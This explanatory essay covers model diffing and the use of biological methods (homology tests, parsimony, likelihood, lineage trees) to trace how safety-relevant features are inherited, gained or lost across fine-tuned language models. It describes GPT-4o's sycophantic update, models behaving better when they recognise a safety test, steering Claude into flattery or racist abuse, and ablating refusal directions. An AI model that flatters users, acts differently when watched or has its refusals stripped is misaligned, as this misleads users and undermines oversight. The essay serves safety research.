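# Tracing how safety-relevant features are inherited, gained and lost across fine-tuned language models

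## Models, features and the comparison of a model with its parent

A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one. Its predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so most developers start from the weights of an existing model and train them further. This further training is called fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model's parent is the model whose weights it started from, and it often has siblings that started from the same weights.

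Model diffing compares the internals of two models to find how they differ. Safety researchers mostly use it on a parent model and a fine-tuned version of it, to learn what the fine-tuning changed. For example, they may want to know whether fine-tuning preserved the mechanism by which the model refuses dangerous requests, or whether it introduced a habit of flattery.

### From base model to chat model to fine-tune

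The line begins with pre-training, in which developers spend weeks or months adjusting a network's weights until it predicts a vast body of text well. The result is a base model, which only continues text. It may well follow a question with another question, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

Post-training turns the base model into a chat model, which answers users as an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. First, supervised fine-tuning trains the model on ideal responses that humans or existing models wrote. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The chat model can then be fine-tuned further. A medical company might train it on radiology data, and developers keep fine-tuning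 their own models after release. The parent of a fine-tune can therefore be a base model or a chat model.

A fault can enter at any of these steps. Pre-training text contains lies, flattery and advice for criminals, and a base model learns to continue all of it. Supervised fine-tuning passes on flaws in the example responses. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded, which may differ from what the developer wanted. A later fine-tune on a narrow task can weaken refusals learned at an earlier stage. The research post *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* says that many worrying behaviours emerge during fine-tuning, but adds in a footnote that base models can probably show them too, and that fine-tuning may mainly change how often they appear and what triggers them. Finding a fault in a chat model therefore doesn't, by itself, show when it was introduced.

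### Activations, features and latents

As text passes through a model, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, called an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries, so an activation is a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in this space that both predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. Researchers nearly always look for the simplest such structure, a direction, and measure how strongly the feature is present by projecting the activation onto it. This works often enough to be useful, but a single direction captures some concepts badly because they lie along curved surfaces or spread over several subspaces.

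Individual neurons make poor features because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. One explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network meant to separate these features. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of strengths, one per latent, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds the results to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the strengths, which pushes the SAE to use few latents.

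An invented example with two dimensions and three latents shows what the penalty does. Each direction has length 1.

| Latent | Direction | Text on which it is active |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | Chemistry |
| B | (0, 1) | Requests for instructions |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | Requests for help with a chemical weapon |

Take the activation (6, 4). The autoencoder could rebuild it as 6 × A + 4 × B, with strengths that sum to 10. It could also use 3 × A + 5 × C, since (3, 0) + (3, 4) = (6, 4), with strengths that sum to 8. Both are exact. With λ = 0.1 the first costs 1.0 and the second 0.8, so training favours the second, and B stays at zero. (The cheapest solution of all sets A and C very slightly lower, at about 2.97 and 4.97, because a small error costs less than the penalty it saves. The name for this is shrinkage.)

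B does not activate here, even though the text contains a request for instructions. Barez and colleagues list this as a known failure of sparse autoencoders called feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one and the general one stops activating where it should. Anyone who watched only B would conclude that the model had not detected the request. An inactive latent is therefore weaker evidence that a feature is missing than an active one is that the feature is present.

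Dictionaries trained on real models can be very large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's chat model. The largest had about 34 million latents. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents were active, and these explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the largest dictionary's latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

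According to Barez and colleagues, two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their latents. Separate dictionaries for a parent and its fine-tune would therefore differ widely even if the models were identical. Researchers avoid this problem by using one dictionary for both models. They either apply the parent's dictionary to the fine-tune or train a joint one, called a crosscoder.

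### Steering and ablation

A latent that is active on refusals may have nothing to do with producing them. To find out, researchers intervene while the model runs.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation without changing the weights. In the example, adding 5 × C to the activation (3, 0), which represents plain chemistry, gives (6, 4). If the model now refuses a harmless chemistry question, C has some causal effect on refusal. Ablation removes a direction's contribution from the activation. Removing C's contribution from (6, 4) gives (3, 0), and if the model no longer refuses, its refusal of that prompt depended on C.

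Steering does not require an autoencoder. A common way to find a refusal direction is to take the average activations on prompts that a model refuses and subtract the average on matched prompts that it answers. Adding this direction to the model's activations, or removing it from them, can strongly affect whether the model refuses.

The results of both tests are easy to overinterpret. A direction that controls refusal may be one of several, and ablating it may have little effect if other parts of the network carry the same information. Strong steering can also push a model into states it would never reach on its own. When Templeton and colleagues set a latent for hatred and slurs to twenty times its highest observed value, Claude produced racist abuse. They noted that this does not mean the model would do so in normal operation.

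### Which features bear on safety

Templeton and colleagues call a feature safety-relevant if it is plausibly connected to how AI systems may cause harm. They acknowledge that this definition is broad, and that knowing about lies is different from being capable of lying or actually lying. A model that helps people spot fraud, for example, needs some representation of deception. A deception feature in a fine-tuned model is therefore unremarkable unless it is active when the model itself is answering, on inputs where the same feature was inactive in the parent.

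With refusal, the danger is that a model loses it. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user, is more like an ordinary fault. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for sycophantic praise in Claude and set it to five times its maximum activation. When a user claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses", the unsteered model politely explained that the saying was old, while the steered model called the user a genius.

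Awareness of being tested is on the list because it can distort every other measurement. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which steering this awareness shifted safety-relevant behaviour, though the size and direction of the shift varied between models. The feature seems to extend beyond particular test formats. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of six open-weight models, a probe built from simple pairs of contrasting prompts also worked on benchmarks not used to build it.

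### Why compare a model with its parent

Ordinary safety tests find only the problems that somebody thought to test for. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) likens auditing a new model from scratch to searching a million lines of code for security flaws without knowing what they look like. Programmers reviewing an update have an easier task because they read only the fifty lines that changed. If fine-tuning changes little and the parent is well understood, auditors of a fine-tuned model should likewise be able to focus on what changed.

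The measured share of weights that fine-tuning leaves unchanged varies with the training method and the test of equality. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had stayed the same. Supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the count with a stricter test of equality and got 36% to 92% for reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning.

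Even the high figures are due in large part to rounding. Models usually store weights in a 16-bit format, in which a single update smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size does not change the stored number, as *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains. Reinforcement learning makes small updates, so many of them are lost to rounding. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. But rounding is only part of the explanation. They also compared five models that different reinforcement learning runs had produced from one parent, and found that the runs changed more of the same weights than chance would predict, so the parent partly determines which weights change.

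Activations are a better guide to features than weights are. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that activations before and after supervised fine-tuning point in nearly the same direction, even after substantial training. This gives some support for using one dictionary of features for both models. It is weaker evidence that safety is unchanged, because a new feature can matter for safety while barely changing the overall activation. For example, if fine-tuning adds a component that is at right angles to the original activation and a tenth of its length, the cosine similarity between the old and new activations is still 0.995.

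The premise that post-training changes a model only lightly may also weaken with time. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates how best to divide a fixed computing budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for models with 50 million parameters to about 28% for models with 680 million. These models are tiny and the trend may not continue, but at such shares post-training is a substantial part of training.

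Comparing two models may not require looking inside them. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, had a language model describe the systematic differences between two models' answers. It performed about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and usually described the differences at a more useful level of abstraction. To justify the extra work, internal comparison has to find changes that the answers do not reveal, such as a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger.

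### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Researchers often cite a case in which ordinary testing failed. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The model did well in standard evaluations and users in a small trial liked it, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy.

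*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* says that model diffing might have caught the new behaviour in GPT-4o, and Anthropic writes that comparing the updated model with its predecessor might have flagged it before release. Neither team ran its method on GPT-4o, and Anthropic says that it has not yet tried its tool on frontier models. A single comparison can also produce thousands of candidate features, only a few of which matter, so somebody would have had to pick out the right one. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway. A named feature backed by a steering experiment might have been more persuasive than the testers' impression, but this is a guess about how people would have responded as well as about what the tools would have found.

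### Four possible answers

For any feature in a parent or its fine-tune, the comparison can come out in four ways.

- The fine-tune inherited the feature unchanged. It is active on the same inputs in both models and has the same effect.
- The fine-tune inherited the feature, but training amplified or suppressed it, or changed when it is active. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) proposes this for models trained to reason at length: the base model may already have the reasoning mechanisms, and the training may teach it when to use them.
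- The feature is new. The parent had nothing that corresponds to it.
- The feature is lost. The parent had it, and nothing in the fine-tune corresponds to it any longer.

Fine-tuning may create fewer new features than it appears to. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model of training in which a feature that is absent when post-training starts stays absent throughout, so post-training can only change existing features. This result may not hold for real networks, but Barez and colleagues warn that dictionary methods regularly report features as new when they are not. Fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction, say from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), and these methods cannot tell a rotated feature from a new one. It is just as hard to establish that a feature has been lost, because suppressed and deleted features can both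 be inactive on every prompt a researcher tries. Steering can sometimes distinguish them by showing that an inactive direction still controls behaviour.

All four answers apply only if one of the two models is the parent of the other, which is not always the case. OpenAI says that each update of GPT-4o involved new post-training, and that its post-training starts from a pre-trained base model, so the sycophantic version and the one before it may have been siblings. If a comparison had found a feature for restraint only in the earlier version, that version might have gained the feature in its own post-training, or both might have started with it and the later one lost it. Researchers would need to examine the base model or other relatives to tell which had happened.

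## How biologists infer inheritance, gain and loss

When two related species differ in a trait, biologists have to work out whether one gained it or the other lost it, usually without their common ancestor, which died out long ago. They use two kinds of tool. Tests of homology check whether two species share a trait because both inherited it. Character reconstruction, or ancestral reconstruction, infers which ancestors had a trait and on which branches of the family tree it appeared or disappeared.

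### Characters, states and homology

A character is a trait that varies between species, and its states are the forms it can take. For example, legs are a character with two states, present and absent. For language models, the character could be a feature that drives refusal of dangerous requests, with state 1 if a model has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. This coding is crude because a feature that fine-tuning has halved in strength still counts as 1. A study of amplified and suppressed features would need more states or a continuous scale.

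Two traits are homologous if both descend from the same trait in a common ancestor, as a human arm and a bat's wing both descend from an ancestral forelimb. Convergence is similarity that arose separately. Bats and birds evolved wings separately, since their last common ancestor had none, but their wings are still homologous as forelimbs. A claim of homology therefore has to specify the level of comparison. A reversal is a return to an earlier state. The distant ancestors of snakes had no legs, later ones gained them, and snakes lost them again. Similarly, chat training might add a refusal feature that the base model lacked, and a later fine-tune might remove it. The fine-tune and the base model would then both lack the feature, but the fine-tune would not have inherited its absence.

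In 1982 the palaeontologist Colin Patterson set out three tests of homology. Under the similarity test, two structures should resemble each other in their parts, position or development. The conjunction test rules out homology if one organism has both structures. A creature with both arms and wings, like an angel, would show that its wings are not modified arms. The congruence test, the hardest to pass by accident, checks whether the trait groups species the same way other traits do. Bat and bird wings pass the first two tests, because they look alike and no animal has both, but they fail the third. Bats share fur, milk and many other traits with other mammals, and a tree that grouped bats with birds because of their wings would require all those traits to have evolved twice.

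Homology is harder to determine when separately evolved structures rely on the same inherited genes, a pattern biologists call deep homology. Insects and vertebrates evolved their limbs separately, but *Fossils, genes and the evolution of animal limbs* (Shubin, Tabin and Carroll, 1997) showed that similar regulatory genes organise both, and suggested that a common ancestor may already have had this system more than 500 million years ago. *Deep homology and the origins of evolutionary novelty* (2009) extends the argument to animal eyes and the horns of beetles. *Primer and interviews* describes a famous experiment with Pax6, a gene that helps to build both the single-lens eye of a mouse and the compound eye of a fly. When researchers activated the mouse gene in a part of a developing fly that does not normally form an eye, the fly grew extra compound eye tissue there.

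Shared genes do not prove that a common ancestor had the structure. The gene distal-less is active in vertebrate limbs and in the tube feet of starfish and their relatives, though these structures are clearly not homologous. *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* adds butterfly eyespots to the list. According to *Conservation and co-option in developmental programmes*, the common ancestor of these animals probably had no legs and perhaps had only small outgrowths of the body wall.

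Fine-tuned models may often gain the same trait independently by building on features they inherited. For example, if two fine-tunes of one parent both start to flatter their users, the habit may be new in each, but both may use a representation of praise that they inherited. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* notes that biologists find it hard to identify the inherited precursors of a trait. Researchers who study language models can at least look for these precursors in the parent model.

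### Parsimony on a tree of four fine-tunes

In a hypothetical example, a chat model has two fine-tunes, X and Y. X is the parent of models A and B, and Y is the parent of models C and D. Biologists write this tree as ((A,B),(C,D)). Only A, B, C and D are still available, and researchers find a refusal feature in A, B and C but not in D. With 1 for present and 0 for absent, the states are 1, 1, 1, 0.

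The principle of parsimony is to prefer the history with the fewest changes. Walter Fitch's algorithm, which *Analysis on the reconstruction accuracy of the Fitch method* describes as the first parsimony method for ancestral states, finds such a history in two passes over the tree, as *Ancestral Reconstruction* (Joy, Liang and colleagues, 2016) explains. The first pass goes up the tree and gives each ancestor the set of states that its two children share. If they share none, the ancestor gets all the states of both, and the count of changes rises by one. The second pass goes back down, and each node takes its parent's state if that state is in its own set.

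1. A and B are both {1}, so X gets {1}.
2. C is {1} and D is {0}. They have nothing in common, so Y gets {0, 1} and the count rises to 1.
3. X is {1} and Y is {0, 1}. They have 1 in common, so the original chat model gets {1}.
4. On the way down, X takes state 1. Y could be 0 or 1, and takes 1 from its parent.
5. C is still 1. D is 0, so the feature disappeared on the branch from Y to D.

The history with the fewest changes has one loss, on the branch to D, while every other history needs at least two changes. For instance, if the original model lacked the feature, X and C could each have gained it. In the one-loss history, the feature in A, B and C is homologous, because an unbroken line of ancestors with the feature connects them.

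With the states 1, 1, 0, 0, the algorithm gives no single answer. It assigns {1} to X, {0} to Y and {0, 1} to the original model. Either X gained the feature or Y lost it, and both histories involve one change. Joy and colleagues give a similar example of an imaginary plant genus whose ancestor could have relied on either bees or hummingbirds for pollination. Fossil evidence settles the matter in their example, and a surviving copy of the original model would do the same here.

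Real family trees of models are often flatter than this, with many models fine-tuned from one parent. Parsimony then assigns a missing parent the state that most of its children have.

### When likelihood gives a different answer

In Fitch's algorithm every change costs the same, whether it is a gain or a loss and however long the branch. Likelihood methods replace the count with probabilities. In the simplest version, an absent feature appears at rate α and a present one disappears at rate β. The probability that a feature present at the start of a branch of length t is absent at its end is

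β / (α + β) × (1 − e^(−(α + β)t)).

Replacing the β in the numerator with α gives the probability of a gain. The formula allows for several changes on one branch and assumes that the chance of a change depends only on the current state, not on how the language model reached it. *Phylogenetic typology* (Jäger and Wahle, 2021) uses the same kind of statistical model to study how word order changes in human languages.

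The probability of a whole history is the product of the probabilities on its branches. The table compares three histories of the four fine-tunes, first with a 10% chance each of gain and loss on every branch, and then with a 50% chance of gain and a 2% chance of loss. We assume the original model was equally likely to have or lack the feature. The table omits the resulting factor of one half because it is the same for every history.

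| History | Changes | Gain 10%, loss 10% | Gain 50%, loss 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original had the feature and D lost it | 1 | 0.059 | 0.018 |
| The original lacked it, and X and C gained it separately | 2 | 0.0066 | 0.060 |
| The original had it, Y lost it and C regained it | 2 | 0.0066 | 0.0047 |

When gains and losses are equally likely, the single loss is nine times as probable as either alternative. When gains are common and losses rare, two separate gains are more than three times as probable as the single loss. The feature in C would then be convergent with the feature in A and B.

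A full calculation adds up the probabilities of all possible histories instead of comparing a few. Felsenstein's pruning algorithm does this efficiently by working from the tips of the tree to the root. For this tree, given the same observations, the probability that the original model had the feature is 89% under the equal rates and 22% under the unequal rates.

Realistic rates of gain and loss would probably differ from branch to branch. Developers use chat training to add refusals, so gains should be common there, while narrow fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Joy and colleagues report that likelihood methods tend to beat parsimony when some characters change faster than others, but that the methods of the time could not handle rates that varied over time. Branch length is also hard to define. It could be measured in training steps, tokens of training text or distance moved by the weights,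 and a short fine-tune with large updates may change a model more than a long one with small updates.

Four models are also far too few to estimate the rates. Jäger and Wahle used 1,626 languages from 175 separate lineages. They cite the linguist Maslova's warning that a trait can be common because languages tend to change towards it, because an ancestor that had it happened to leave many descendants, or because the earliest languages happened to have it. The warning applies to models as well. If most open models refuse some request, their developers may all have trained them to refuse it, or hundreds of fine-tunes may have inherited the refusal from one popular parent.

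### How detection errors imitate losses

Both methods give wrong answers if the states of A, B, C and D are wrong. For example, a test might miss a feature 20% of the time when it is present. If all four models kept the feature and the misses are independent, the chance that it seems lost in at least one is 1 − 0.8^4, or about 59%. Researchers who applied parsimony to these results would infer losses in most cases, although none took place.

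The chance that a zero is a real loss depends on how common real losses are. Suppose Y had the feature, fine-tunes lose it 2% of the time, and the method misses it 20% of the time but never gives false alarms. D then shows a zero with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.216, and about 9% of these zeros (0.02 / 0.216) are real losses. If fine-tunes lose the feature 10% of the time, the share rises to 36%.

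Testing D again with another method helps only if the two methods miss different features. A second test with the same dictionary, for example, would again miss any feature that the first test missed because of feature absorption. One dictionary may also miss the feature in all four models, and the researchers would then wrongly conclude that the family had never had it.

False alarms produce apparent gains. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a feature that all four models lack has a 19% chance of being detected in at least one. Likelihood models can account for both false alarms and misses by giving each reading a probability that depends on whether the feature is actually present. Fitch's algorithm does not account for these errors, so the researcher has to deal with them before running it.

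Tests of behaviour can record a trait as lost when the model still carries it. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, gave three copies of the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a preference for owls and passed it down through ten generations of models. The tenth generation still mentioned owls in 21.1% of answers to questions about choosing an animal. When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, the rate fell to zero on all twenty test prompts, but a probe of the activations remained positive on all twenty. They then measured how a tenth-generation model's activations differed from the original Qwen's and added that difference to the original, which began to mention owls even without the system prompt.

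### Testing whether two features are homologous

Patterson's tests need some adapting to apply to features. Researchers can compare two features' directions, the text that activates them and the effects of steering them. They can also trace a feature through checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes similar criteria for deciding when two models have the same circuit: the circuit's function, its position in the network, when it develops, how it relates to other components and which region of the weights it occupies.

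**Matching direction.** In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is usually within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.9 between a feature in the parent and one in its fine-tune is therefore not due to chance. The comparison works because the fine-tune starts with the parent's coordinates. Separately trained models don't share coordinates, and *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out that their autoencoders' features have no built-in correspondence either.

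But a matching direction in two siblings does not prove that they inherited the feature. Vo and colleagues trained their three owl-loving models in separate runs, with different random starts and different samples from one pool of examples. The shift in each model's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.975 with the combined shift of the other two. Their common parent never mentioned owls in 300 answers, so the three models had gained the feature separately, in nearly the same direction. Presumably the parent already had some representation of owls that all three runs built on, which would make this a case of deep homology.

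**Matching activation contexts.** If two features are active on the same text, they probably detect the same thing, at least on the kinds of text sampled. This test also works on unrelated models, and many features and circuits recur in models trained separately, so a match is little evidence of descent. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of this universality, in which models converge on the same algorithms but represent them differently, from a strong form that would let detailed findings carry over more easily between models.

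Models with no common ancestor can develop the same function at about the same point in training. Trott looked for attention heads that focus on the preceding token in four sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models, with nine random starting points for each size. These heads tended to emerge at around 1,000 training steps in all four sizes, though their positions in the network varied more. Some similarity doesn't even require training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that its untrained models scored 0.864 on a standard measure of representational similarity, against 0.612 for trained ones, so a high score means little until researchers compare it with an untrained baseline.

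**Matching causal effect.** Researchers can steer the fine-tune with the parent's direction and check whether its behaviour changes as the parent's does. This is the most useful comparison for safety because it tests the model's behaviour, but it has limits as a test of descent. In the fly experiment, a mouse gene triggered eye growth, but the fly's own developmental processes built the eye. Similarly, a parent's refusal direction might trigger refusals in a fine-tune whose later layers now produce them differently. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers an algorithm for estimating whether two models share a mechanistic explanation without first finding it. The algorithm could reveal such a difference, but a match would not establish descent, because unrelated models can also share a mechanism.

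A failed causal test does not rule out homology. Biologists think that jaws evolved from gill arches, which had a different function. Similarly, a fine-tuned model could inherit a feature whose function then changes, and an auditor who knew only that the feature was homologous might wrongly assume that it still worked as before.

Continuity through checkpoints is the most direct evidence of descent. Suppose a feature's direction rotates by 5.3 degrees between consecutive checkpoints. After ten such steps in the same plane, the cosine between the first and last directions is only 0.60, and someone who compared only those two might mistake the last for a new feature. Each consecutive pair has a cosine of 0.996, so the checkpoints show one feature turning gradually. They can't rule out that the feature vanished and returned between two saves, especially if the saves are far apart.

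The conjunction and congruence tests also have rough counterparts for language models. Under the conjunction test, if a fine-tuned model has both the parent's feature and its supposed successor, the successor is probably something else, unless the dictionary has split one feature into two latents. The congruence test checks whether the pattern of a feature's presence and absence across models fits the family tree supported by other evidence, such as developers' records or the models' weights.

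### Saphra's case for an evolutionary approach

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, argues that interpretability researchers rely too much on finished models. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she warns that some structures in a finished model may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, having been useful only early in training. Others may be side effects that were never useful. Ablation doesn't necessarily reveal either kind. She explains in *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (Quanta Magazine) that removing a neuron can damage a model because the neuron interacts strongly with others, even if it doesn't do the job researchers attribute to it.

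Saphra's most detailed example, in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, is about attention heads that follow grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. These heads appear in BERT and similar models, which learn by filling in missing words. Earlier researchers had found that removing them did more harm than removing other heads. But across 25 separately trained models, Saphra and her colleagues found no significant correlation between the strength of this structure and grammatical ability. During training, the structure appeared abruptly at about 20,000 steps, and grammatical ability jumped soon afterwards. Grammatical ability stayed poor when they suppressed the structure throughout training, and the jump came earlier when they promoted it. Observing training and intervening in it together gave much better evidence of a link than comparing finished models had.

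In another of Saphra's examples, which is closer to comparing sibling models, her co-authors had repeatedly fine-tuned text classifiers and found clusters of models that generalised differently. The clusters might have been separate endpoints of training, or one might have contained slower runs still moving towards the other. Checkpoints showed that some runs became trapped, while others moved to the better cluster. Similarly, a fine-tuned model that seems to lack its sibling's feature may just have stopped training earlier.

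Saphra concedes that causal claims need interventions, and that some simple claims, such as which inputs activate a neuron, need no training history. She also acknowledges that companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints and that researchers can seldom compare several training runs of a large model. An auditor might object more strongly that a model's current behaviour is what matters, and that a good causal test of the finished model can establish it wherever the feature came from. Saphra answers that knowing why a model works as it does helps predict its future behaviour. That seems right for a fine-tune that will be trained further, but it is less clear for a model that nobody will change again.

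The biological comparison is also loose. One training run has no population and no offspring, so it resembles the growth of an embryo more than the evolution of a species. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* makes the same distinction, likening the study of training to developmental anatomy and the comparison of several networks to comparative anatomy. Descent in the ordinary sense begins when someone fine-tunes a copy of the model. The looseness of the comparison doesn't weaken Saphra's practical advice to repeat an analysis at several checkpoints.

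### Where models differ from species

The main advantage of studying models rather than organisms is that a model's ancestors often survive. Researchers who can download a parent model can run the same experiments on it and its descendants, so they don't have to infer the parent's state. However, some ancestors may be missing. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), which presents a method for working out which model descends from which, explicitly assumes that no intermediate model is missing.

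A surviving ancestor is especially valuable when a trait tends to change in one direction. Joy and colleagues describe an experiment in which biologists bred T7, a virus that infects bacteria, so that they knew its true family tree. The virus makes clear spots, called plaques, in a layer of bacteria, and these tended to shrink over the generations. Parsimony methods failed to recover the ancestor's plaque size, and correcting the error required samples from intermediate generations.

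Changes from fine-tuning can also favour one direction, because developers choose what to train for. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. On average, sibling fine-tunes had more similar metadata than parent and child, the opposite of what random mutation would produce. Licences differed between parent and child in 15% of cases, and 84% of these changes fitted a single overall order, broadly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. If most fine-tunes of a restrictively licensed parent switched to the same permissive licence, researchers using parsimony would wrongly assign that licence to the parent. Similarly, if developers routinely trained refusal out of their fine-tunes, the siblings would all lack it, and researchers could wrongly infer that their parent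 had never had it.

A model can also have several parents, because developers sometimes merge the weights of two or more models. The family tree then becomes a network, and Fitch's algorithm no longer applies. Laufer and colleagues compare merging to sexual reproduction. They left merges out of their similarity analysis, noting that they are considerably rarer than other ways of deriving a model.

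Traits can also pass between models through training data, and a tree based on weights can miss this. In the owl experiment, each new generation was a fresh copy of the same Qwen chat model, trained only on number sequences that the previous generation had written. In a tree based on weights, the ten generations are siblings whose parent had no preference for owls. A reconstruction on that tree would find ten separate gains, even though each generation had passed the preference to the next. Vo and colleagues note that in the original experiments, this kind of transfer worked only if teacher and student shared a starting model or behaved alike. They also picked two of their three chains because a large share of the teacher's output had survived filtering.

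No published study appears to have run formal character reconstruction on the internal features of language models. Laufer and colleagues come closest, but they traced licences, languages and tasks listed in the models' published descriptions. In machine learning, Cabezas, Izbicki and Stern (2023), in *Hierarchical clustering*, applied formal ancestral reconstruction to the variables of ordinary datasets, such as the chemical composition of ceramics, using trees that grouped items by similarity. *LLM DNA* (2025) infers a family tree of language models and suggests that backdoors and other vulnerabilities probably pass down it, but does not reconstruct the features behind them. The gap may exist partly because researchers can often examine the parent model directly. Reconstruction would be most useful for families in which a developer never released an intermediate model.

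## Reconstructing which model descends from which

Parsimony and likelihood methods take the family tree as given, and if the tree is wrong, they put gains and losses in the wrong places. Suppose that models A and B have a refusal feature while C and D lack it. On the tree ((A,B),(C,D)), a single change explains this pattern, and A and B inherited the feature from the same ancestor. If the true tree is ((A,C),(B,D)), the pattern requires at least two changes, and A and B may have gained the feature separately.

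Comparing just two models also depends on identifying the right parent. If an auditor compares a fine-tune with a chat model when the fine-tune started from the base model, every feature that chat training added will look like one that fine-tuning removed.

For open models, the parent's name usually comes from the download page on Hugging Face. Uploaders don't have to name a parent, and nobody verifies the ones they name. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* points out that the entry can be wrong without any dishonesty, because the uploader made a mistake or a third party re-uploaded the model. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, counted about 3.27 million models on the site on 23 November 2026, including some 442,000 for generating text, so checking them all by hand is impractical.

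Several methods now infer descent from the models themselves. Some need only the text a model generates, some need the probabilities it assigns to text, and some need its weights.

### Trees from what models write

PhyloLM borrows its method from population genetics. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, treat a prompt as a gene and the token that follows it as an allele, one of the variants a gene can have. A model then resembles a population. Just as 60% of a population may carry one allele, a model may continue a prompt with one particular token 60% of the time. The similarity of two models is

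S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²),

where P(a|g) is the probability of token a after prompt g and each sum runs over all prompts and tokens. The distance between the models, known as Nei's genetic distance, is −ln S. For example, take a single prompt that one model continues with "the" 80% of the time and "a" 20% of the time, while another splits 60% to 40%. Then S is 0.56 / √(0.68 × 0.52), or 0.94, and the distance is 0.06.

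The prompts are fragments of maths or coding problems, cut off after 20 to 100 characters. A prompt that every model completes in the same way, such as "May the force be with", would not help tell models apart. Yax and colleagues chose 128 prompts with 32 completions each, or 4,096 short queries per model. If two models divide text into tokens differently, PhyloLM compares the first four characters of their completions instead.

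The next step is to turn the distances into a tree. Starting by joining the two closest models fails when some models have changed more than others. In this invented example, A and B are siblings and so are C and D, but B and D have had much more fine-tuning.

| Distance | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

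A and C are the closest pair, but they are not siblings. Neighbour joining, the algorithm that PhyloLM uses, corrects for this by accounting for each model's distance from all the others. With four models, a pair's score is twice the distance between the two models, minus each one's total distance to the other three. A and C score 2 × 3 − 14 − 14 = −22, while A and B score 2 × 5 − 14 − 20 = −24. The algorithm joins a pair with the lowest score, in this case A and B or C and D, replaces it with an inferred ancestor, and repeats.

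Yax and colleagues tested PhyloLM on a family descended from Mistral 7B, an open model whose derivatives have well-documented parents. Using outputs from the five models at the tips of the family tree, PhyloLM recovered the branching exactly with maths prompts. With coding prompts, it also recovered the branching but put the root in the wrong place. In a larger set of 111 open and 45 closed models, most families formed clear clusters, but OPT, Pythia and Falcon were partly mixed together. These three families have no common parent, but their developers trained them on versions of the same web crawl.

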